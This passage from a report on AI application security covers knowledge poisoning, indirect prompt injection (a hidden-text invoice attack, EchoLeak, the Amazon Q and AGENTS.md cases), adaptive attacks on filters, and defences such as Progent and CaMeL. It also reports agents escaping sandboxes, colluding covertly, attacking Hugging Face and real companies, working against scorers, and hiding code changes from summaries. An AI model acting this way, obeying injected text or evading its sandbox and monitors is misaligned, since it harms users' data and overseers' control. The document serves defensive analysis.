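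### What each defence misses

The insurer can stop the false bulletin most easily at the first step. If the contractor's login can write only to the folder for price lists, and the assistant takes coverage rules only from the policy folder, the attacker can't use that login to change the coverage rules. But the attacker can still raise the prices in the lists, which may make an inflated invoice look reasonable. Write permissions also don't stop false text that arrives by a legitimate route, such as a handler's note that quotes a customer. They help least with an agent's memory, because the agent itself has permission to write to it. Developers can let the agent write only to a few fixed fields, such as a customer's preferred contact method, and keep each customer's notes separate, though this makes the memory less capable.

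A source record shows where each document came from, who added it and when. For training data, Google recommends recording both lineage, meaning how developers transformed each dataset and which models they trained on it, and provenance, which also covers the infrastructure and cryptographic signatures. In the insurer's store, a record would show that the bulletin came from the price-list contractor. The record prevents the payment only if the search uses it, for example by ignoring any coverage rule that the underwriting department hasn't signed. Otherwise it only helps investigators later. If the attacker steals an underwriter's login, the bulletin's source record will look legitimate.

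Filters look for suspicious content instead. Zou and colleagues tried removing texts with improbable wording and rephrasing each question before the search, but neither defense was enough. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a filter that looks for texts focused heavily on the target question, as planted texts are, because genuine ones usually have a broader scope. The false bulletin fits that description, but so would a genuine bulletin about slow leaks. Filtering training data is harder still. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls it impractical for experts to screen a whole training dataset. Kakkad and colleagues describe clean-label poisoning, in which the planted examples look legitimate and have correct labels, so a reviewer may find nothing wrong with them.

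Alber and colleagues filtered the model's output instead, comparing its medical statements with a database of verified relationships between medical terms. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the filter caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The insurer could similarly have the payment service check each claim against a table of exclusions before paying it. This would have stopped the claim for the rotten floor if someone had correctly recorded the cause of the damage. But if the insurer put every exclusion into a table, it would have less need for a model that reads policies.

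Held-out tests use examples that developers keep out of training, such as old claims whose correct outcome they know. They are poor at detecting triggers and, as the medical benchmarks showed, can also miss misinformation. They are better at detecting a false document, provided developers run them regularly on the live document store rather than on a clean copy. If one claim in 500 involves a slow leak, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none (0.998²⁰⁰), in which case the test would miss the false bulletin. Developers should include at least one claim for every exclusion in the policy.

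When all of this fails, the insurer can restore the last clean copy of its document store, rebuild the search index and add back the legitimate documents that arrived since. To do this, it needs regular copies of the store and a source record that shows when the bulletin arrived. Restoring the store removes the bulletin but not what the assistant has already derived from it. The agent's notes have to be rolled back separately, and someone has to review every slow-leak claim since the bulletin arrived. If the insurer has fine-tuned a model on those claims, it should go back to the previous weights and train again without them, because continued training on clean data may leave some of the effect in place. If the hosted model's pretraining data is poisoned, the insurer has to rely on the supplier or switch to another model.

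## How text becomes action in connected systems

The false bulletin worked by misinforming the claims assistant about the policy. An attacker can also write instructions for the assistant's model. This is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive in an email, document or web page rather than from the user. The assistant carries out many of the model's requests automatically, so a sentence in an invoice can cause it to send an email, search a database or make a payment.

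### Why the model mixes up instructions and material

The assistant sends the model the developers' instructions and the customer's email in one text. Suppliers put special markers between the parts and train the model to give the developers' instructions priority. But the model has learned how to respond to these markers only from examples, and no separate program enforces the boundary. Every token, including those from the email, can affect the reply.

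In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A database can use SQL's grammar to keep commands and values apart, but ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. "Send the file to the assessor" is an instruction if a claims handler types it, but data if it appears in an email the handler wants summarised. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably taught models to keep the two apart.

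The assistant can't ignore every request in an email either, because customers write to a claims department with normal requests, such as asking the insurer to pay the plumber directly. The developers want the model to act on some requests from strangers but not others.

Models can also mistake data that an attacker wrote for trustworthy data. An email tool typically gives the model a block of text in which punctuation separates the sender's address, which the mail system supplies, from the body, which anyone can write. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that imitates this punctuation inside the body, so that the rest of the body looks to the model like a second email from a trusted colleague. An ordinary program would still read it all as one email. When the data was in JSON, a common format, the attack worked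 against six models 31% to 43% of the time, and it could succeed even when the imitation was inexact.

### From an invoice to a data leak

Suppose the insurer's developers also let the assistant look up any customer's record, because water damage often involves neighbours, and send emails to ask for missing documents.

1. An attacker emails a claim for water damage with a PDF invoice. The invoice contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice.

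2. The PDF library extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and the assistant adds it to the model's input.

3. The paragraph reads like an internal procedure. It states that an outside assessor needs the records of other customers in the same street before the insurer can settle the claim. The model treats this as part of its task.

4. The model replies with a request to look up those records. The assistant does so with its own login and adds the customers' names, addresses and bank details to the text.

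5. The model then requests an email to the assessor, at an address given in the invoice. The assistant sends the records, and the attacker receives them.

6. Finally, the model proposes an ordinary payment for the claim, so the handler sees nothing unusual.

The attacker needed no password or malware. The customer database and the mail server each received a valid request from an authorised program. The payment service's limits did not matter because the attacker wanted data. Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in agents an authorisation problem rather than a content problem. That fits this case well, since the insurer had allowed the assistant to read and send far more than most claims require.

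### Three conditions for a serious leak

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system with access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He applies it to a Microsoft product in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). For agents, the last condition should also include tools that change something, such as a payment service. The insurer can consider removing each condition.

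The developers could remove most of the assistant's access to private data by making the lookup return only the record of the customer whose claim is open. The attacker in the example would then get only their own file. But the assistant could still send fraudulent emails in the insurer's name, or propose a payment for damage that the policy excludes.

Untrusted text is harder to remove, because a claims assistant must read emails from strangers to do its job. The insurer could build a separate assistant that reads only internal documents, but outside text would still reach it through the contractor's price lists, handlers' notes that quote customers, or a poisoned document in the store.

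Without its email and payment tools, the assistant could only display text to a handler, but a false summary could still persuade the handler to approve a bad claim. Some display programs can also send data out, such as by loading an image from an address that the model wrote. A web search can also leak data, because the search terms can contain a customer's bank details.

Restricting the lookup is probably the best first step for the insurer. It prevents the large leak and adds little work, because a handler can look up the neighbour in the few claims that need it.

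### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this information by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. When an employee asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led the model to write sensitive information into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

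Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and each had a gap:

- A filter looked for injected instructions, but the email was worded like a normal request to its human recipient.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it didn't recognise one of the ways to write them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

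Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the advisory rated the flaw critical. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

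EchoLeak is strong evidence that this kind of leak was possible in a widely used product. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a production system, but the only known theft was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft found no sign of exploitation against customers. The attack is commonly called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to use Copilot.

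Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and requested the attacker's web address from there, so an employer that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed the leak.

The insurer's developers could block the image route by displaying the model's replies as plain text, without images or clickable links. This would be less convenient for handlers, but the developers would no longer need a filter that recognises every way to write a link.

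### Instructions for coding agents

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, someone inserted a malicious instruction into the extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the build system had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

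TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* reports that the altered version of Amazon Q was available from 17 to 19 July. The added text contained instructions for the agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from running. A person who claimed to have written it said they had deliberately disabled it to expose weak security. Both explanations are consistent with AWS's finding that no customer systems changed.

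The attacker went through the project's release process, as in the LiteLLM attack, rather than injecting instructions by email. The new part was an instruction in plain English. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls could miss it, and so could a reviewer who skims changes to text files. David Strauss of the web company Pantheon told TechTarget that even a readme file could now plausibly affect tools that use AI. Changes to text that an agent will read therefore need the same careful review from developers as changes to code.

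Attackers could also exploit Amazon Q without access to the release process. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that a malicious file could lead the assistant to run certain commands without asking the developer. The developer first had to open a chat and deliberately access the file, but invisible characters could hide what it contained.

Many coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, treat a project's `AGENTS.md` file as trustworthy. The file describes the project's conventions, such as how to name functions. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's security testers describe adding a malicious library they wrote to a small practice program. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it replaced `AGENTS.md` with its own instructions. A developer then asked Codex to change a greeting. Codex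 instead inserted a five-minute delay into the program, along with a comment with instructions for other AI tools not to mention the delay in their summaries.

This attack requires a malicious library that already runs on the developer's system. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little risk beyond what such a library already poses. That is largely right, because the library could do harm directly. But the agent's change becomes part of the project's own code and stays there after the developers remove the library. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary of the change may also miss it. The insurer's developers can reduce this risk by making `AGENTS.md` read-only during builds and by reading the changed lines themselves.

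### How filters and trained resistance hold up

Most early defences try to make the model resist injections or to catch injections before they reach the model. Their developers often tested these defences on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try different wording. An adaptive attack imitates this by having a program or person write an injection, observe how the defended system responds, and use the result to write a better one.

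Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections, and others to stop users from getting harmful material out of a model. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

One defence repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on that request. Fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Adaptive attacks also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 2% for fixed attacks.

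Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many successful injections read like ordinary business text, such as a company rule about deleting temporary files. A filter strict enough to stop these would also block many legitimate emails. In a separate competition, more than 500 people attacked the defences, and together they succeeded in every scenario tested.

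Unlike someone who emails an insurer, these attackers could see the filter's score after each attempt. But anyone can download three of the four filters and practise on a private copy. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because these are easy to install and stop careless attackers. The insurer could reasonably use one, as long as its developers don't give the assistant more access because of it.

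Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants knew which action to trigger and could read the preceding conversation, so these rates probably overstate what a stranger would achieve with one email.

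But a determined attacker will try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). Some situations therefore seem much harder to attack than others, but 63% is still far too high for an assistant with unrestricted access to customer records.

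By autumn 2026, attacks from the public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. They had groups of AI agents search for injections, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. The agents could reliably deceive even models that had done well in public tests, and they were more successful when they ran on more capable models.

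The attackers' goals in this experiment were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's vital signs during a request about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to measure whether a model follows outside instructions even when there is no obvious harm for it to recognise. A model might refuse more often if the attacker wanted bank details. The researchers also switched off Google's protections around its Gemini models. The results therefore don't predict how often theft would succeed, but they show that a low score against last year's attacks is weak evidence of how a model will do against next year's.

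### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Developers can also restrict what a model can do once an injection has deceived it, on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Narisetty and colleagues compare several designs that do this, each with a component outside the model that checks the actions the model requests. Most of these components apply fixed rules, so an attacker can't use persuasion to get an exception.

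The simplest version gives each tool narrow permissions. The insurer's lookup tool could take the customer number from the open claim instead of from the model's reply. The email tool could send only prepared messages, and only to the address on file. The injected paragraph might still deceive the model, but the model couldn't retrieve the neighbours' records or email the assessor.

Progent, a research system, checks every tool call against a list of rules. Its developers report that it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small model and measured a drop from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack they wrote by hand did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a small result from a weak model and a single attack method. A stronger attack might do better.

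Rules that apply to one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each is a normal administrative task, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

Another rule restricts an agent's actions based on what it has already read. Once it has read an email from a stranger, it needs a trusted person's approval to take sensitive actions. This applies a computer security principle from the 1970s that untrustworthy information must not control trustworthy operations. The rule is safe but inconvenient for a claims assistant, which starts nearly every task by reading a stranger's email.

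Willison's dual-model design avoids some of this inconvenience by dividing the work between two models. One plans the task and can request tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. For the insurer, the first model would receive only a notice that a claim has arrived, and would plan to extract the cause and amount, check the policy and propose a payment. The second would read the email and invoice, then return a cause from a fixed list and the amount as a number. An injection could make the second model return the wrong cause, but couldn't add a search for the neighbours' records to the plan.

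CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. A special interpreter checks this information before every tool call. If the claims assistant used CaMeL, it could email a neighbour's bank details only to someone allowed to see them.

These designs make agents less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Developers also have to rewrite their agent to use CaMeL, while Progent can run in front of an existing one. For the insurer, much of the lost usefulness would be in handling unusual claims. If a customer's email mentions that her neighbour's insurer has already paid half the bill, a plan made before the email was read would have no step for checking this, and a handler would have to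 take over.

The labels can also be wrong. If a handler copies part of a customer's email into a request to the assistant, the system may treat the customer's words as the handler's own. Choi and colleagues demonstrated a related gap in defences that separate instructions from data. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded against these defences at most 0.7% of the time, but false data disguised as trustworthy succeeded up to 50% of the time. In one attack, a comment on a public code project appeared to come from its maintainer, and coding agents ran the malicious commands in it. This is another reason for the payment service itself to check the account number against the customer's record.

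Most published results for these designs come from tests against fixed collections of attacks, the method that made filters look much better than they were. There is still good reason to expect the designs to hold up better than filters, because an attacker can beat a filter just by finding new wording but has to find a harmful action that a fixed rule allows. Developers can make such actions rare by writing rules that allow fewer actions overall.

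### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data can't fully solve prompt injection. It starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Whether an agent should send a file depends on who asked, who will receive it, who it is about, what it contains and under what authority it would be sent. An attacker can lie about any of these without writing anything that looks like an injected instruction.

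Suppose someone emails the insurer to say that a handler has already approved a new kitchen by telephone. The assistant should proceed if this is true, but proceeding would help a fraudster if it is false. If the assistant has no way to check, it receives the same text in both cases and must proceed with the same probability, *p*. It therefore accepts a false claim of approval with probability *p* and rejects a true one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so the developers can lower one only by raising the other.

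Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested this with an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Their attacking model rewrote emails until the assistant sent a message that the user hadn't authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The model's most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. Emails written to attack Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked against GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time. Two versions of a widely used filter performed at about chance level when distinguishing emails that claimed false authority from similar ones that didn't.

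The title overstates what the paper proves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their result applies only when the agent can't verify a claim, and that whether it can depends on how developers build and use it. The insurer's assistant could look for the handler's approval in the claims system instead of relying on the email. A program can also record what the user actually typed, so a forged message inside an email need not count as permission. This record would defeat the most successful method in their experiment.

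Checking has limits too, because each check covers only certain facts and attackers can invent a story about something else. Permission rules remove the need to judge whether a story is true, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that they also block legitimate requests. The objection is fair, though how much it matters depends on how much trouble a refusal causes. If the insurer's assistant passes a doubtful claim to a handler, the customer waits a day longer, but an assistant that runs someone's whole mailbox would have to interrupt its user constantly.

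Some failures happen without an attacker and are easier to fix. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a message containing one request the user had authorised and one the user hadn't, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Developers should state such limits in the system prompt, but they also need to enforce them in the email tool, because an attacker can try to get the model to ignore any instruction in the prompt.

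OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, Narisetty and colleagues report. That seems likely to remain true for a general-purpose assistant that acts on whatever it reads. The claims assistant has a much narrower job, so its developers can list the facts that justify a payment, decide which ones they can confirm from the company's own records, and send every claim that depends on other facts to a handler.

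## When a security failure becomes a catastrophe

If the claims assistant pays a fraudulent invoice, the insurer loses some money but can try to recover it. If it emails the bank details of customers on one street to a stranger, the leak can't be undone, but the customers can open new accounts and the insurer can keep operating. Both are ordinary security failures, even though the second does some permanent damage. A catastrophe harms a very large number of people or a service they depend on, and much of the harm is irreversible. It also destroys or overwhelms the means of recovery, such as backups, spare equipment and staff who can work without the system.

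No exact threshold separates a security failure from a catastrophe, and the same attack can result in either. If attackers delete an insurer's claims records, the insurer can recover after about a week of disruption, provided it has a backup the attackers can't reach. Otherwise, it loses the records for good. If the same attack hits most of a country's insurers just after a flood, thousands of households can't pay for repairs, and no other insurer has the staff to take over their claims.

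### When many applications fail together

Suppose 100 companies each run an AI-enabled application, and each application has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one application fails per year (100 × 0.01), whether the failures have separate causes or a single shared one. But the chance of a very bad year is completely different:

| | Separate, independent causes | One shared cause |
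|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 10⁻²⁰⁰ (0.01¹⁰⁰) | 1% |

Real applications fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared component accounts for only a tenth of each application's risk, or 0.1% a year. The chance that all 100 fail together is then still about 0.1%, compared with 10⁻²⁰⁰ if their failures were independent. A shared component can therefore cause few of any one company's failures and still account for almost all the risk of a joint failure.

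The insurer's own risk is 1% in every version of the example, so it has little reason to pay for protection against the joint failure. Recovery is also harder when everyone fails at once. One company can hire outside specialists to clean up its systems, but 100 companies would compete for the same specialists on the same day.

AI-enabled applications share many components. The malicious LiteLLM packages could reach any team that installed the newest version during the same few hours, and many applications rent their models from the same few suppliers. Using a second supplier helps if the first one's service goes down, but it helps less against prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails written to attack one company's model often worked against other companies' models too.

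### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped and attacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems without being told to.

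According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

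Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

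The isolation failed at a shared service. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software packages through an internal service that had one. Many sandboxes used the same credential for this service, so the agents could leave messages for each other there. Once they found flaws in the service, they could also use it to reach the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

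- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the package service down. The next day, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests and blocked the routes it knew about.
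- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the tests. By the next day, the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online through the same service.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and it connected the two events on 20 July.

The alarm came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and six days after that attack ended. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

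Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed chances, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats them as the main lesson. The missed chances explain why the attack got so far, but not why the agents began it. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the main model involved to be very persistent, then gave it tasks that may have had no solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 were unsolved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

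The investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answer to their task but believed the scorer would reject it because they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

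Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the list of missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own account. That account is more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but it may be incomplete.

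The attack was serious but not a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Companies can replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers. It would be more worrying if an intruder with such access tampered with something that Hugging Face distributes, because many applications could then fail from the same cause. The agents did change one private code repository, but the change never reached production.

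### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been working on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve attacking a system to find a hidden token. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

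In the first incident, the exercise used an invented company whose name matched a real website. When the model couldn't reach the invented company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued even after identifying the system as real.

In the second, a model published a malicious Python package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. A three-day delay on new packages would have protected an ordinary developer, but a malware scanner can't wait, so it has to run packages in an environment with no credentials worth stealing.

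In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models needed only simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords and using pages that didn't require a login. Yet the earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

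Six runs in 141,006 broke into a real system, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would include about 43 such runs, and a laboratory can run enough tests to make even rare failures likely. The rate also depends heavily on how well the environment is configured, so it might not hold elsewhere.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and use a monitor that can end a run. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet" rather than "you do not have internet access", so that the limit still applies if a connection turns out to exist.

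Closing the connection would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which one of the same models took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and send each other messages. Its founder said that he wrote none of the code himself and left it to an AI tool. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the website as ordinary visitors and found within minutes that anyone could read and change everything in its database (Wiz, *Hacking Moltbook*).

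Moltbook used Supabase, a hosted database service that lets a website send every visitor a public key. The key is safe as long as the developer also sets rules for which rows each visitor may see or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave every visitor access to the whole database. The database contained 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included keys to other companies' services.

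Moltbook needed several attempts to fix the problem and closed the last gap early on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The first fix protected the most sensitive tables but still let anyone edit public posts, which Wiz demonstrated by changing one.

The damage could have been much larger because attackers could edit posts. Thousands of agents read Moltbook, and some may have had access to their owners' email or files. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post and reached many of these agents at once.

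### AI that controls physical equipment

Software can usually be restored from a copy, but that doesn't undo the harm to people who drank contaminated water. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes in places such as power stations, water treatment plants and factories. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

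Suppose a water plant uses a model to calculate how much chlorine to add, and an attacker feeds it false sensor readings. If the model only makes recommendations, an operator can compare them with a manual water test before changing the dose. If the model controls the pump, the wrong dose may enter the supply before anyone checks it. CISA warns that problems with such active systems can escalate before operators notice, and that AI can tie processes more closely together, making it easier for one failure to cause others.

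The operator may also be less able to help than the plant's safety plan assumes. People who rely on an automatic system for years can forget how to run the equipment manually, which removes one of the main ways to recover.

False alarms are also a problem, because an operator who has learned to ignore them may ignore a real one. Suppose a model checks a pump every minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of its checks. That is about 526 false alarms in 525,600 checks a year. If the pump has five real faults a year and the model catches them all, about 99% of its alarms are false.

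CISA recommends sending data from the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. An attacker who takes over the AI system then has no direct route to the pumps. Plants should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. Staff can check the AI's output against other sensors or their own observations.

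This advice is voluntary and describes risks and precautions rather than past attacks. It notes that plants typically use simpler predictive models close to the equipment and keep language models in their business systems. Severe physical harm through a language model would therefore usually require a plant to go beyond this practice, or an attacker to get from the business systems into the control network.

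### How likely the severe cases are

None of the incidents above was a catastrophe. In most of them, attackers or agents exploited familiar weaknesses: leaked credentials, weak passwords, missing access rules and overly broad permissions. This fits Jaushin Lee's observation that real AI supply-chain incidents mainly involve developers' everyday tools. Catastrophic harm from a poisoned model remains a projection from experiments.

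The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were also unusual because both companies had reduced their normal safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the setup and instructions it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model training, and says it is cautiously optimistic that better controls can address the risk.

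On the other side, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last such warning. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately and other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, the safeguards behind the hundredfold reduction would give little protection, because a criminal would choose a model without them or try to remove them.

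The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that the risk is low. In the example of 100 applications with one shared cause of failure, a shared component with a 1% chance each year of bringing down every application still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a failure (0.99¹⁰). Ten years without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the component is sound. The example doesn't show that the risk is high either, and nobody has enough relevant experience to estimate it reliably.

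Large-scale damage by agents with broad access is more plausible than a disaster caused by a poisoned model, which would require several steps that nobody has observed outside experiments. The agent scenario is more plausible because the July attack already combined autonomous action, speed, shared infrastructure and late detection, but it lacked an attacker who wanted to cause harm and a target whose loss would be hard to repair.

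### What developers could have prevented

An application developer could have prevented some of these failures completely and others only in part:

| Case | What developers could have done | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Set access rules on the database and tested them as a visitor without an account | Very little |
| Anthropic's tests | At the affected organisations, required strong passwords and logins, and kept credentials away from untrusted packages | Anthropic and Irregular left the internet connection open |
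| Hugging Face | At Hugging Face, limited what its dataset servers could reach. Elsewhere, kept access tokens out of public files | OpenAI ran the tests and responded late, and some of the software flaws were previously unknown |
| Industrial control | Given the AI system read-only access and built a way to switch it off | The plant's managers decide where to use AI and whether staff practise manual control |

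Moltbook is the clearest case for teaching developers about security, although it also supports having database services or coding tools set access rules automatically. The Hugging Face attack is a weaker case because staff who already knew about suspicious activity let the tests continue, and a programming course would not have changed that decision. Still, the developers who built OpenAI's test environment could have taken the sensible precaution of giving each sandbox separate credentials.

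The insurer's developers can't make a shared model or library safe for everyone, but they can limit how much damage their own application does before someone notices a problem. If the claims assistant pays 20 claims an hour and a fault begins at 6 p.m. on Friday, it could make 1,260 wrong payments by 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Even with the limit of €2,000 per payment, the loss could reach €2.52 million.

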